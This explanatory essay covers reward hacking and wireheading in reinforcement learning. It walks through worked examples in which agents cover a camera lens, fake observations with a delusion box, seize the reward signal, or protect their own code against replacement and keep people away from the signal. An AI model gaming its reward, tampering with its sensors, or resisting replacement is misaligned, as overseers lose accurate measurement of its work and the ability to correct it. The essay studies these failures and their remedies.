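# Reward Functions Defined on Raw Observations: How They Go Wrong, How Agents Exploit Them, and What Helps

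## Observations, states and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act so that a numerical score, the reward, is high over time. Outside a simulator, the rule that computes the reward works on data a computer can read, such as a camera image, a log or a screenshot, but the people who wrote the rule want a result in the world, such as a clean floor, a program that runs or an object in a robot's grip. Most of the time, a cleaner floor gives a cleaner image. The reward goes wrong when the agent finds a way to make the image look cleaner without cleaning the floor.

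### The learning loop

A cleaning robot that is scored using its own camera illustrates these terms. At any moment, the flat it cleans has a *state* s, which includes the positions of the crumbs, the chairs and the robot, and whether anything covers the robot's lens. The robot takes an *action* a, such as driving forward or switching on the suction. The flat then moves to a new state s' with probability T(s' | s, a). The new state is uncertain because, for example, a wheel may slip or a cat may walk in. The robot then receives an *observation* o, which is the next camera image. A small program computes the *reward* from this image, for example 1 if it shows no dirt and 0 if it does. Then the robot acts again.

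The *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks its actions from what it has observed so far. Training adjusts the policy so that actions which lead to high reward become more frequent. What counts is the discounted sum of all the rewards to come,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts about a third as much. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the sum a second reading: it equals the total reward the agent can expect if the run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step. The closer γ is to 1, the more it pays to spend many steps on something that brings reward for good afterwards. That holds for learning the way to the dustbin, and it holds just as well for learning to cover the lens.

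None of this implies that the robot wants reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes a network's tendencies during training, and that the trained agent probably won't come to value the reward signal above all else. This matters a lot for predicting what trained networks will do, but it doesn't change which policies score highest.

### States the agent cannot see

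In the simplest model, the Markov decision process, the agent sees the state s itself. A robot with one camera doesn't, so the standard model for it is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This adds an observation kernel O(o | s', a), the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s'. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and a T-junction like an L-junction. In the flat, the camera image is the same whether or not there are crumbs under the sofa.

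Since one image fits many states, a sensible agent keeps track of what it has seen and done. It can do so with a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b'(s') = O(o | s', a) · Σ_s T(s' | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

In an invented example, the robot starts with a 50% probability that the kitchen floor is dirty. Its camera returns a clean-looking image 90% of the time when the floor is clean and 10% of the time when it is dirty, so a single clean-looking image lowers the probability of dirt to 10%. If the robot instead sticks a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, and its model of the world includes that fact, the probability stays at 50% because the image would look clean whether or not the floor was dirty. The robot still receives the full reward if the reward is computed from the image.

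### Two reward functions, and why designers use the worse one

The photograph would earn nothing in the textbook POMDP, because the reward there, R(s, a), is a function of the state and the action. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) object in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* that a real reward always depends on some observation of the state, which an agent can corrupt. Africa and Ting (2025) therefore use two reward functions in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. The implemented reward R(o) depends only on observations and is used in training. The intended reward R*(s) depends on the true state, and the agent never receives it. For the robot, R(o) is 1 when the image shows no dirt, and R*(s) is 1 when there is no dirt.

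In a simulator, a designer can implement R*(s) directly because the positions of all the dirt are stored in memory. In a real flat, the scoring program can get information about the dirt only through sensors, which provide an observation o rather than the state s. Adding a second camera or a human inspector who looks at photographs makes o richer but doesn't turn it into s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot. The goal is a clean office, but the robot can confirm this only through imperfect perception, so its designers end up using rewards based on something like the number of messes it sees.

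Theory does offer a way out. As Amodei and colleagues note, some reward on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, provided it may depend on the whole history. One way to build it is to score the belief state instead of the image:

R(b) = Σ_s b(s) R*(s)

Putting a photograph over the lens does not change b, so it earns the agent no reward. But to compute this reward, a designer needs correct versions of T and O, a definition of R* for every possible state, and the agent's full record of actions and images. Amodei and colleagues judge such rewards too hard to use in most cases.

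*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a related result, which shows that a good reward can exist and still be of little use. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then there is a reward on histories that encourages the task and not the tampering. It rewards the agent only for as long as the agent has followed exactly that policy. In the paper's example, an agent must push a diamond to a goal area on a grid, and it is rewarded for moving one step up, moving one step right, and then stopping. Designers go back to R(o) because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, anyone able to write such a reward could have written the policy and skipped the learning.

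### Two routes to a clean picture

The reward that the robot can expect on its next step is

E[R(o) | s, a] = Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) · Σ_o O(o | s', a) R(o)

The action a appears twice on the right: in T, where it changes the flat, and in O, where it changes which image the flat produces. The expected intended reward, E[R*(s') | s, a] = Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) R*(s'), depends on a only through T, so changing the image alone does not affect it. Africa and Ting call an action "task-focused" if it influences the observation only through the state, so that O(o | s', a) = O(o | s'). Vacuuming is task-focused, but switching the camera feed to a stored picture is not.

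*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small gridworld in which a robot can raise its reward by removing dirt or by hiding it. The grid has 25 cells, four of them dirty, and one disposal bin. The robot can move, vacuum, or cover the dirt in its cell with a rug, and it can carry one unit of dirt at a time. The intended reward counts deliveries to the bin, but the implemented reward is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that do not appear dirty. Picking up a unit of dirt raises this count by one, and so does covering it. Covering takes one action once the robot is on the dirt, whereas delivering the dirt also requires a trip to the bin, which adds nothing to the count.

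The definition of a task-focused action wrongly includes covering dirt with a rug. The rug is part of the room's state, so covering the dirt changes the sensor's reading through the state, just as vacuuming does, and the sensor itself works as before. Everitt and colleagues recognized this problem. If "state" means everything there is, a camera always shows whatever is in front of it, and holding a picture up to the lens doesn't change that relationship. They instead call it tampering when the agent pushes the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features, here the dirt, outside the range its designers intended. Turning the robot's head changes what it sees of the dirt but stays within that range, while painting the lens does not.

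This makes the definition depend on somebody's intentions, and its boundary is vague. For example, it is unclear whether a robot that parks in front of a clean wall is tampering or only looking elsewhere. But a definition that ignored intentions would miss the rug case, which is the sort people worry about. The two routes, then, are to change the dirt or to change what the image reveals about it.

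### Misspecification, gaming, input tampering, wireheading

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward that somebody implemented and the one they intended. It exists before the robot acts, and it can stay harmless. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for clean images may clean very well if it cannot reach its own lens. The essay *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want* uses the example of a reward for blue pixels and concludes that alignment is a property of a reward function in an environment, not of the function alone.

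*Reward gaming*, also known as reward hacking, is behaviour that gets a high R(o) but a low R*(s). In lecture notes on *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy uses King Midas to distinguish it from misspecification. Midas's wish that everything he touched should turn to gold was the misspecification, and the golden food and golden daughter were the reward hacking. An agent can game a reward without interfering with any sensor. In Osei's grid, the robot can pick up a unit of dirt and drive around with it until time runs out. The sensor correctly reads the cell as empty, but the dirt has not reached the bin. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans and makes new messes so it can clean them.

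*Input tampering* changes the reward function's input without bringing about what the designers meant the function to detect. The photograph over the lens and the rug are both examples. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The most extreme case is the "delusion box", a device that gives an agent complete control over its own inputs.

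*Wireheading* means taking control of the reward signal or of the process that measures it. The name goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively, even forgetting to eat. Majha and colleagues describe a robot that finds the memory address holding its reward and writes the highest possible value there. The robot's camera can still work perfectly. Wireheading overlaps with input tampering when an agent takes over the whole camera feed, because the feed is both the reward function's input and part of the measuring process.

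These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking requires a better-specified reward, while wireheading requires an architecture in which the agent cannot come to control its reward signal. A better formula does not prevent wireheading because, as Amodei and colleagues explain, even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, comes from some physical sensor or set of transistors, which an agent with enough access can alter.

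Authors do not agree on the names. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* keeps "wireheading" for direct tampering with the reward signal, and gives a name of its own to the case in which an agent rewrites its reward function. Its reasoning turns on where each problem comes from. Input tampering needs only a reward function that cannot see the whole state. Rewriting the function or the signal also requires that the agent's own machinery be part of the world it acts on. One commenter would rather call all three wireheading, on the grounds that a single remedy, judging plans by a model of the world, deals with all of them; another doubted that it does. Here is how five works would label two things the cleaning robot might do:

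| Work | The robot disables its camera | The robot overwrites its stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | reward hacking | wireheading, one form of reward hacking |
| Majha and colleagues | wireheading | wireheading |
| Everitt and colleagues | input tampering | reward function tampering, "sometimes called wireheading" |
| *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | input tampering | wireheading |
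| Africa and Ting | wireheading, a subset of reward hacking | wireheading, a subset of reward hacking |

Usage can be inconsistent even within one paper. Everitt and colleagues write in their introduction that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later call input tampering a specific kind of gaming. Newer work draws different distinctions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates "reward hacking" with training and studies "specification gaming" in deployment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms and instead distinguishes flaws in the scoring rule from flaws in the environment, though it concedes that this boundary is fuzzy. The definitions above follow Amodei and colleagues, and Africa and Ting, in treating wireheading as a special case of reward gaming.

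In the cases that follow, R(o) diverges from R*(s) for rewards based on camera images, human ratings of video and logs, prediction, a learned model of the world, and a model's own grades. Remedies such as more sensors or feedback that the agent cannot influence prevent some of the ways an agent can get an undeserved score, but not all of them.

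## Rewarding blue pixels: one image, many possible worlds

In his 2019 essay *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner considers a reward based on the best imaginable judge of camera images. A wise and moral person studies each image from the agent's camera for as long as it takes and then grades it, and the grade becomes the reward. Turner thinks this still fails, because one image fits many states of the world. An all-black image could mean almost anything. An image of people dying could show real deaths or a perfect forgery, and wisdom doesn't help the judge tell which.

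Turner concludes that for a farsighted agent that can work out the best plan but cannot see the whole world at once, there may be no reward on single images under which the best plans are the ones the designers want. He leaves wireheading aside, so the problem arises even if the agent never tampers with the reward signal.

The same problem arises with measurements other than camera images. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes and disputes a passage in which the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose basing rewards on "grounded signals" such as profit, exam results, likes or energy consumption. A high exam result, for example, could come from a student who knows the subject or from one who saw the answers beforehand.

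### Blocks, paint and a wire guard

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, illustrated the argument in a summary he drafted for a newsletter. In his example, designers want an agent to collect all the blue blocks in a room, so they reward it for having blue in its observations. This might work very well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but it won't if the agent also has a brush and some blue paint, because it can then earn the reward by painting things blue.

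In this example with invented numbers, a fixed camera takes a 100-pixel image at every step, and a robot earns one point for each blue pixel. Six blue blocks lie outside the picture. The robot can carry one block into view per step, and each block then fills 10 pixels. Or it can use three steps to fetch a brush and raise it to the lens, after which every image is completely blue. A wire guard keeps blocks away from the lens but lets the brush through.

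With a discount factor γ of 0.9, gathering the blocks is worth

10 + 20γ + 30γ² + 40γ³ + 50γ⁴ + 60γ⁵/(1 − γ) ≈ 469

and painting the lens is worth

100γ³/(1 − γ) = 729.

So the robot that maximizes reward paints. Without any paint in the room, gathering is the better plan, though the reward function is exactly the same as before. But if somebody then takes the guard off, the robot can pick up one block and press it against the lens, which beats everything else:

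| Plan | Possible when | Blue pixels at each step | Worth at γ = 0.9 | Worth at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry six blocks into view | always | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 60, … | 469 | 39 |
| Paint the lens | there is paint | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, … | 729 | 25 |
| Hold a block against the lens | the guard is off | 0, 100, 100, … | 900 | 100 |

The last column shows why Turner's argument needs a farsighted agent. At γ = 0.5, the later reward from painting the lens doesn't make up for three steps without reward, so the robot gathers blocks. Shortsightedness doesn't prevent the robot from putting a block on the lens, though, because that brings reward almost at once.

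Nobody could work any of this out from the rule "one point per blue pixel" alone. A designer also has to know about the paint, the guard, and whatever else the robot could do. Turner adds that a designer who takes all this into account is choosing numbers that happen to steer the agent well in one particular room, and is no longer grading what the agent sees.

### What a better formula cannot do

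Perhaps counting blue pixels is just a crude rule. But suppose two states s₁ and s₂ produce each image with the same probability. Then for every reward function R whatsoever,

Σ_o O(o | s₁) R(o) = Σ_o O(o | s₂) R(o)

If the lens is painted blue, six neatly piled blocks and six scattered ones produce the same all-blue image. The intended reward R* differs between these two states, but any R(o) must give them the same reward.

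The ideal judge could still give each image the average of R* over the states that might have produced it, weighted by each state's probability. But those probabilities depend on what the agent does. Before training, a very blue image probably comes from many blue objects, but once the robot has learned to paint, it comes from paint. A grade that was right on average when the judge gave it can therefore be wrong after the agent has trained on it.

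A designer who knows about the paint might give no reward for all-blue images and one point only for an image of the finished pile. If the robot can paint a convincing picture of the pile on the lens, and if that also takes three unrewarded steps, forging is worth γ³/(1 − γ) and piling up the blocks is worth γ⁵/(1 − γ). Forging is now worth more at every discount factor between 0 and 1. The same holds for any other image the designer might reward, as long as painting that image is quicker than producing it without forgery. This reward works fine where forging is slower.

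In a comment under the essay, Turner makes a much stronger claim about AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. He says that every reward that is linear in the red, green and blue values of the camera's pixels leads to doom, except the one that is always zero. He gives no proof there, and the claim depends heavily on AIXI being able to arrange any image.

Turner no longer endorses the essay. He now thinks it was a mistake to treat a reward function as a specification of goals, for the reasons given in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and he compares a reward signal to a learning rate for a single piece of data. The sums above don't depend on which view is right.

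### Letting the reward remember

In the essay, Turner expected the problem to ease if observations are rich. He also exempted from his argument training methods that update the agent on something other than a reward for the current image, such as learning from human preferences, where people judge whole stretches of behaviour. Judges who watch video see more than one frame, though they have other difficulties.

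Turner thought that grading the last n images together would not help unless n were "ridiculously large". In the blue-pixel room, how large n must be depends on the robot's discount factor, γ. Suppose the robot's third image shows the brush approaching the lens, and the reward is zero as long as any of the last four images contains a brush. The brush drops out of the window after step 6, so painting the lens yields no reward until step 7 and is worth 0.9⁶ × 1000 ≈ 531, which is still more than gathering. With a window of six images, painting is worth only about 430, so the robot gathers. But a more patient robot with γ = 0.99 still paints even with a window of 51 images, because painting is then worth about 5,870 and gathering about 5,852.

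A reward function with a small memory of its own can record that a brush has appeared without storing 51 images. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) uses Mealy reward machines, reward functions with a finite number of internal states that change as events occur. Two states are enough here. The machine rewards blue pixels until a brush appears and gives no reward after that. Painting is now worth 0 at any discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) also focuses on rewards that a finite automaton can compute from the agent's history.

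Someone must still know that brushes matter. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* gives a method for learning the machine, with guarantees under mild assumptions, but the method needs correct rewards as training data. Remembering past images also doesn't help if the brush never appears in them. A robot that reaches around from behind the camera produces the same sequence of images as a visitor who leans a blue board against the guard. Recording the robot's actions as well would distinguish these two histories. But combining that record with a correct model of the room means returning to the reward on belief states, R(b), which Amodei and colleagues judged too hard to use in most cases.

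### When the agent can see everything

Turner also exempts environments with nothing hidden. He notes that if the world is deterministic and has finitely many states, some reward on states makes a desirable policy the only optimal one. Much like the reward on histories from Everitt and colleagues, this reward can give one point whenever the agent does what the desired policy would do in the current state, and zero otherwise. The paint on the lens is part of the state, so the reward can depend on it.

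This covers a task that consists of a single policy. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express some other tasks, even when every state is visible. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In the paper, a designer, Alice, must use such a reward to convey a task to an agent, Bob. She can define the task by listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies or ranking trajectories. A reward expresses a list of acceptable policies if every policy on the list is optimal from the starting state and all others are worse. Each of the three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express.

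In one of their examples, Bob should always move in the same direction on a grid, but it can be any direction. Another has two states and two actions, and Bob should take a different action in each state. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. Taking the same action in both states is therefore optimal too, even though Alice wanted to rule it out. This happens because the reward scores each state separately, while her task depends on how the actions in the two states relate.

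Some of the counterexamples are less troubling. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) repeats one in which two policies differ only in what they do in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can distinguish them, but it's hard to see why Alice would mind.

Inexpressible cases also turn up among randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each setting of some small environments, most with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting produced some lists that no reward could express, and the share of such lists grew as the policies on a list became less alike. They also give a method based on linear programming that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists and otherwise shows that none exists. It runs in polynomial time but requires a full description of the environment.

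Memory also helps here. If the state includes Bob's previous move, a reward for repeating that move solves the grid problem. Abel and colleagues leave such rewards mostly for later work, because the state space might have to change too and the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Another option is to give the reward several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that every set of deterministic policies has a reward of this kind that characterizes it, but gives no algorithm yet for checking its conditions.

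The result most relevant to the blue-pixel room is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice therefore has to know which environment Bob will be in. Full observability solves the problem of identical images, but Turner's point that one can only judge a reward together with its environment still partly holds.

### The apricot on the plate

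An agent's environment can also effectively change during learning as the agent becomes able to do more. *Environmental goals* is an article about this problem on Arbital, a website to which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, contributed. In its example, an agent is meant to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room, and a human presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. As long as delivering a real apricot is the only way to get the button pressed, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to deliver apricots. This is no longer true if the agent can easily make fake apricots, take control of the button, or interfere with the button's signal.

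Arbital turns this into a toy problem. Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the world, and E₁ equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complicated input S, standing in for the video, and a simple reward signal R. At first, the designers restrict the agent's actions, for instance by clipping every output to the range from 0 to 0.5. Under this restriction, some of the hidden variables always stay at zero, and R equals E₁. Once the designers lift the restriction, the agent can change those variables, and some of their values bring reward without an apricot more often than trying to put an apricot on the plate does.

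An agent trained in the ordinary way would probably learn to deliver apricots and later switch to the easier trick. The challenge is to build an agent that uses its new freedom to deliver apricots more effectively. Switching off learning after the first phase doesn't count as a solution. Finding a feature of S that always matches E₁ doesn't count either, because a sufficiently capable agent could put a screen in front of any camera.

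One approach is to extend the agent's abilities in several rounds. In the early rounds, an extra signal marks each reward the agent obtained by a trick. The designers then turn this signal off and see whether the agent has learned to avoid tricks in general. Yudkowsky thought this worth trying but ad hoc. An agent trained that way may avoid interfering with the button itself but still not know what to do when a stranger starts interfering with the button. He had more hope for methods that point the agent at the cause of its sense data. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), he asks for a demonstration in which an agent with a causal model of its environment learns a goal about strawberries and sticks to it even when it could fool its own camera.

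### Experiments that come close

Arbital describes the toy problem as untested, and no experiment with all of its parts seems to have appeared since, though there are some similar ones. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong proposed a grid, monitored by a camera, on which an agent should push exactly one block into a hole. *DQN agent in toy control problem* implements it with a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to predict the future reward of each action.

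*MONA* (2025) uses a version with two boxes, called Camera Dropbox. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can push both boxes in and earn the point twice. The experimenters computed the best policy for different planning horizons. Agents with long horizons blocked the camera, and an agent that optimized only its next step did not.

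An agent that looks one step ahead would normally never get a box to the hole, because the moves along the way earn no reward. The experimenters added an approval score for every step, calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. When they added noise to this score, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon long enough for the agent to learn the task but too short for it to learn the trick. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of the experiment, cautions that a short horizon alone is not sufficient, because an agent can still stumble on a trick that is rewarded immediately. Pressing the block against the lens is one such trick.

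This is real progress against tricks that take several steps to set up, but the setting differs from the toy problem. The agent can block the camera from the start, so there is no early phase when reward and goal coincide. The right behaviour also comes from an approval score that already specifies it, so the agent has not learned a goal about boxes rather than camera readings.

Tomato watering, one of the small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), is similar. The agent gets reward for tomatoes that look watered, and there is a bucket that makes them all look watered. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, reached high reward but scored poorly on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses these environments again and lists an observed reward of 7.33 and a hidden reward of 3.51 for one random seed of tomato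 watering. These results confirm the first half of the prediction, that agents take the easier route when there is one, but they don't show whether any training method produces an agent that keeps to the goal as its options grow.

### Could the agent learn what a block is?

Shah agreed with Turner that designers should avoid rewards on observations. He saw Turner's argument as a more general form of the one about wireheading, since it applies to any agent that can find a plan its designers didn't intend. He also pointed to alternatives, including rewards on histories and rewards that depend on the agent's internal reasoning.

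A commenter under the essay suggested going further and computing the reward from the agent's own model of the world. The designers would then only have to identify good states within the model, rather than work out which sequences of images lead to good results, and the agent would work out how to reach those states. The reply was that the designers would first have to specify the model's ontology, the categories in which it describes the world, and that this isn't obviously much easier than specifying the right objective. For example, nobody knew how to build an agent that maximizes the number of diamonds in the physical universe.

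The optimist answered that the designers don't need to define a diamond, because a network can learn the concept. Neural networks had already learned recognizable human concepts, such as the sentiment of a text, without anyone defining them. But a strong optimizer will look for things that fall just inside the learned concept's boundary and that no human would call a diamond. Image classifiers have this weakness, since tiny changes to a picture can make them mistake one class of object for another. The optimist found research on this weakness somewhat reassuring, and recalled a robust classifier that changed its answer from "cat" to "dog" only when the picture was altered enough to really look like a dog.

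By the end, both sides accepted that learned representations could get around the problem of identical images, if one could stop the agent from exploiting errors in them. They disagreed about how hard that would be. Even the optimist expected an imperfect diamond maximizer, one that might, for instance, recognize only stones with the stereotypical diamond shape.

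## The delusion box: which agents choose false observations

A robot that wants to paint its lens blue has to find a brush and spend a few steps painting, and a designer can sometimes make this not worth doing. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau removed all such obstacles by imagining a delusion box, which lets an agent replace anything it observes with anything else. They compared four agents that try to maximize different things, and argued that three of them would choose false observations.

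### How the box works

The delusion box lies between the agent and the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. The box receives an observation oᵉ from the inner environment, and the agent sees only d(oᵉ), where d: O → O and O is the set of possible observations. Each action a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩ has two parts. The agent uses d to program the box and aᵉ to act on the inner environment, for instance by driving forward. Initially, the box leaves observations unchanged. A cleaning robot could load a program that turns every image into one of a spotless floor, and nothing in the inner environment has access to that program.

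The agents are variations on AIXI. Each considers every computer program q that might be generating its observations, gives it a prior probability ρ(q), and discards it once it conflicts with what the agent has seen. For a history h of actions and observations, ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs that remain. A utility function u(h) scores the history, and a horizon function w(t, k) says how much the score at step k counts for an agent deciding at step t. The value of a history is

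v_t(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max_a Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v_t(hao)

where |h| is the history's length. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected value. Since u depends on the history alone, a dirty floor matters to such an agent only if it makes a difference to what the agent observes.

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Steps that count | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | the next m steps, equally | yes |
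| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | all, each half as much as the one before | yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally | yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | only the one m steps ahead | not consistently |

### Seeking reward

The first agent's reward is part of its observation, so the agent can program the box to change the reward to 1 and leave everything else alone. The forum article *Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

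The agent doesn't know from the start that there is a box, so its choice depends on the probability P it gives to the box's existence. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects per step if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P · 1 per step, because it brings full reward if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1. This generously assumes that honest work would bring full reward in a world without a box. The first amount exceeds the second when

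P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5 and P = 0.8, using the box is worth at least 0.8 and not using it at most 0.6, so the agent uses it. With P = 0.6, the bounds are 0.6 and 0.7, which don't determine whether the agent uses the box. At r̄ = 0.5, the agent will use the box once P exceeds two thirds, if not sooner. If the agent already earns 0.9 per step without the box, P may need to reach about 0.91 before it uses the box.

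These bounds apply when the agent can't reverse its choice. An agent that can try the box for one step and then go back needs far less confidence. Suppose it looks 100 steps ahead, expects 0.5 per step from honest work whether or not there is a box, and gets nothing for a step spent trying a box that isn't there. A successful try gains 0.5 on each of 100 steps, or 50 in total, and a failed one loses 0.5. Trying the box therefore has the higher expected reward when P exceeds 0.5/50.5, or about 1%.

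### Seeking a goal, correct predictions or knowledge

For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the shortest series of observations that meets its goal takes 3 steps to fake, while the real work takes 10. Faking is worth at least P/2³ and working is worth at most 1/2¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/128, if not sooner. If the honest route is as short as the fake one, this argument gives the agent no reason to use the box. The forged picture of a finished pile of blocks had the same advantage, since it was quicker to make than the pile.

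A prediction-seeking agent tries to make as few wrong predictions as possible. Each mistake rules out at least half, by probability, of the worlds it still considers possible, so it makes about −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes before it learns that q is the true world. Suppose the prior probability of the true world is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent would then make about a thousand mistakes. But the worlds that contain some delusion box are together more probable than the one true world. If their total prior probability is 2⁻²⁰, the agent needs only about twenty mistakes to become convinced that it has a box. It can then program the box to output something predictable, such as the same image forever, without learning anything more about the true world. This argument doesn't cover the prediction-seeking networks used in experiments, because they don't plan over all possible worlds.

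The knowledge-seeking agent wants to make ρ(h) as small as possible by ruling out as many worlds as it can. A false image doesn't help, because the agent wrote the program that produced it. In the invented example, ρ(h) can't fall below 2⁻²⁰ while the box is on, because the agent can learn at most that it lives in a world with a box. Observing the inner environment with the box off can bring ρ(h) down towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

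This last result is weaker than the others because it concerns an ideal version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning version to behave similarly. "Not consistently" also leaves room for occasional use of the box. They still conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems a large step, since an agent that only wants to know about the flat has no reason to clean it. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) remarks that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs and that knowledge-seeking agents are too specialized to be a general answer. He proposes computing utility from a learned model of the environment instead.

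### An agent with something to lose

Ring and Orseau doubt that a robot with a permanent reward of 1 would sit still and bother nobody. In the second half of their paper, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's code, so the agent has a reason to protect that code.

In one special case, the environment can replace the reward-seeking agent only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box's output to zero. The reward is then 1 for exactly as long as the original code survives, so the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The reward-seeking agent also still observes its environment accurately, because it has falsified only the reward.

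The prediction-seeking agent has a harder time staying safe, because to predict perfectly it must replace everything it sees, and then it can't see danger coming. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, removing threats and negotiating as ways to reach one.

### What the argument takes for granted

No computer could run any of these agents, since each weighs every possible program and every possible future. Real agents plan with small, faulty models and might never work out what a box would do for them. The box is also idealized, because agents can use it without penalty, it can produce any observation, and nobody can switch it off.

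Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as the argument requires, but the same paper gives a reason to question this. If an environment deletes a survival-seeking agent's code for one step each time the agent takes a certain action, the agent eventually stops taking that action for good, even if the action later becomes harmless. An agent that has had one bad experience near the box might likewise never learn what the box does.

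The reward-seeking agent is defined to choose the action with the highest expected reward. This definition leaves open whether training would ever produce such an agent.

### When the agent has to guess its goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must learn its goal from experience. The agent receives a large reward when something about the world pleases its designers, and it must infer what that was. It could hypothesize that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this hypothesis.

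In Arbital's example, a person presses a button when there is an apricot on the plate. An agent might suppose that reward follows apricots or the button's signal. Its experience fits both hypotheses equally well because the two have always occurred together. The agent can test them by triggering the signal while the plate is empty. If reward arrives, the apricot hypothesis is wrong. No such test can refute the signal hypothesis, because all the agent's evidence about its goal comes through the signal. The agent then has a reason to take control of the signal and keep others away from it.

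Cohen and colleagues make the argument for an advanced agent that plans in an unknown environment, and only "given a few assumptions". The agent must be able to think of the signal hypothesis, and it can't start out so biased towards apricots that it never checks. Checking must also sacrifice little reward compared with what the agent could gain, which is easy to satisfy if the agent looks far ahead, as in the earlier calculation for trying the delusion box once.

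The agent must also be able to reach the signal and to win if people resist. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* lists among its assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any winnable game. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends at least as much on the assumptions about power as on the ambiguity of the signal. An agent that can only move apricots on a table could be just as confused about its goal and do no harm.

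Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible solutions and have concerns about each. An agent could plan only a short way ahead, as in the MONA experiment, imitate people, or avoid risks. It could also pick at random from the better actions in an ordinary range (quantilization) or infer its goal from how people behave (inverse reinforcement learning).

### Reward as a teacher of habits

Turner accepts the result for AIXI. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he writes that AIXI would kill its users and then wirehead forever unless its reward was something like a constant. But he doesn't think this matters in practice, because he knows of no training method whose agents approach AIXI as they improve.

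A trained network needn't contain any instruction to choose the action with the highest expected reward. During training, the algorithm uses each reward to make what the network has just done more likely in similar situations. Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Before each reward, the robot was recognizing trash, gripping it and carrying it, so training strengthens those habits. Later the robot finds out that the button causes these changes, but nothing in its training has taught it to seek button presses. If training has given it the goal of putting trash in the bin, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press the button again and less trash would end up in the bin.

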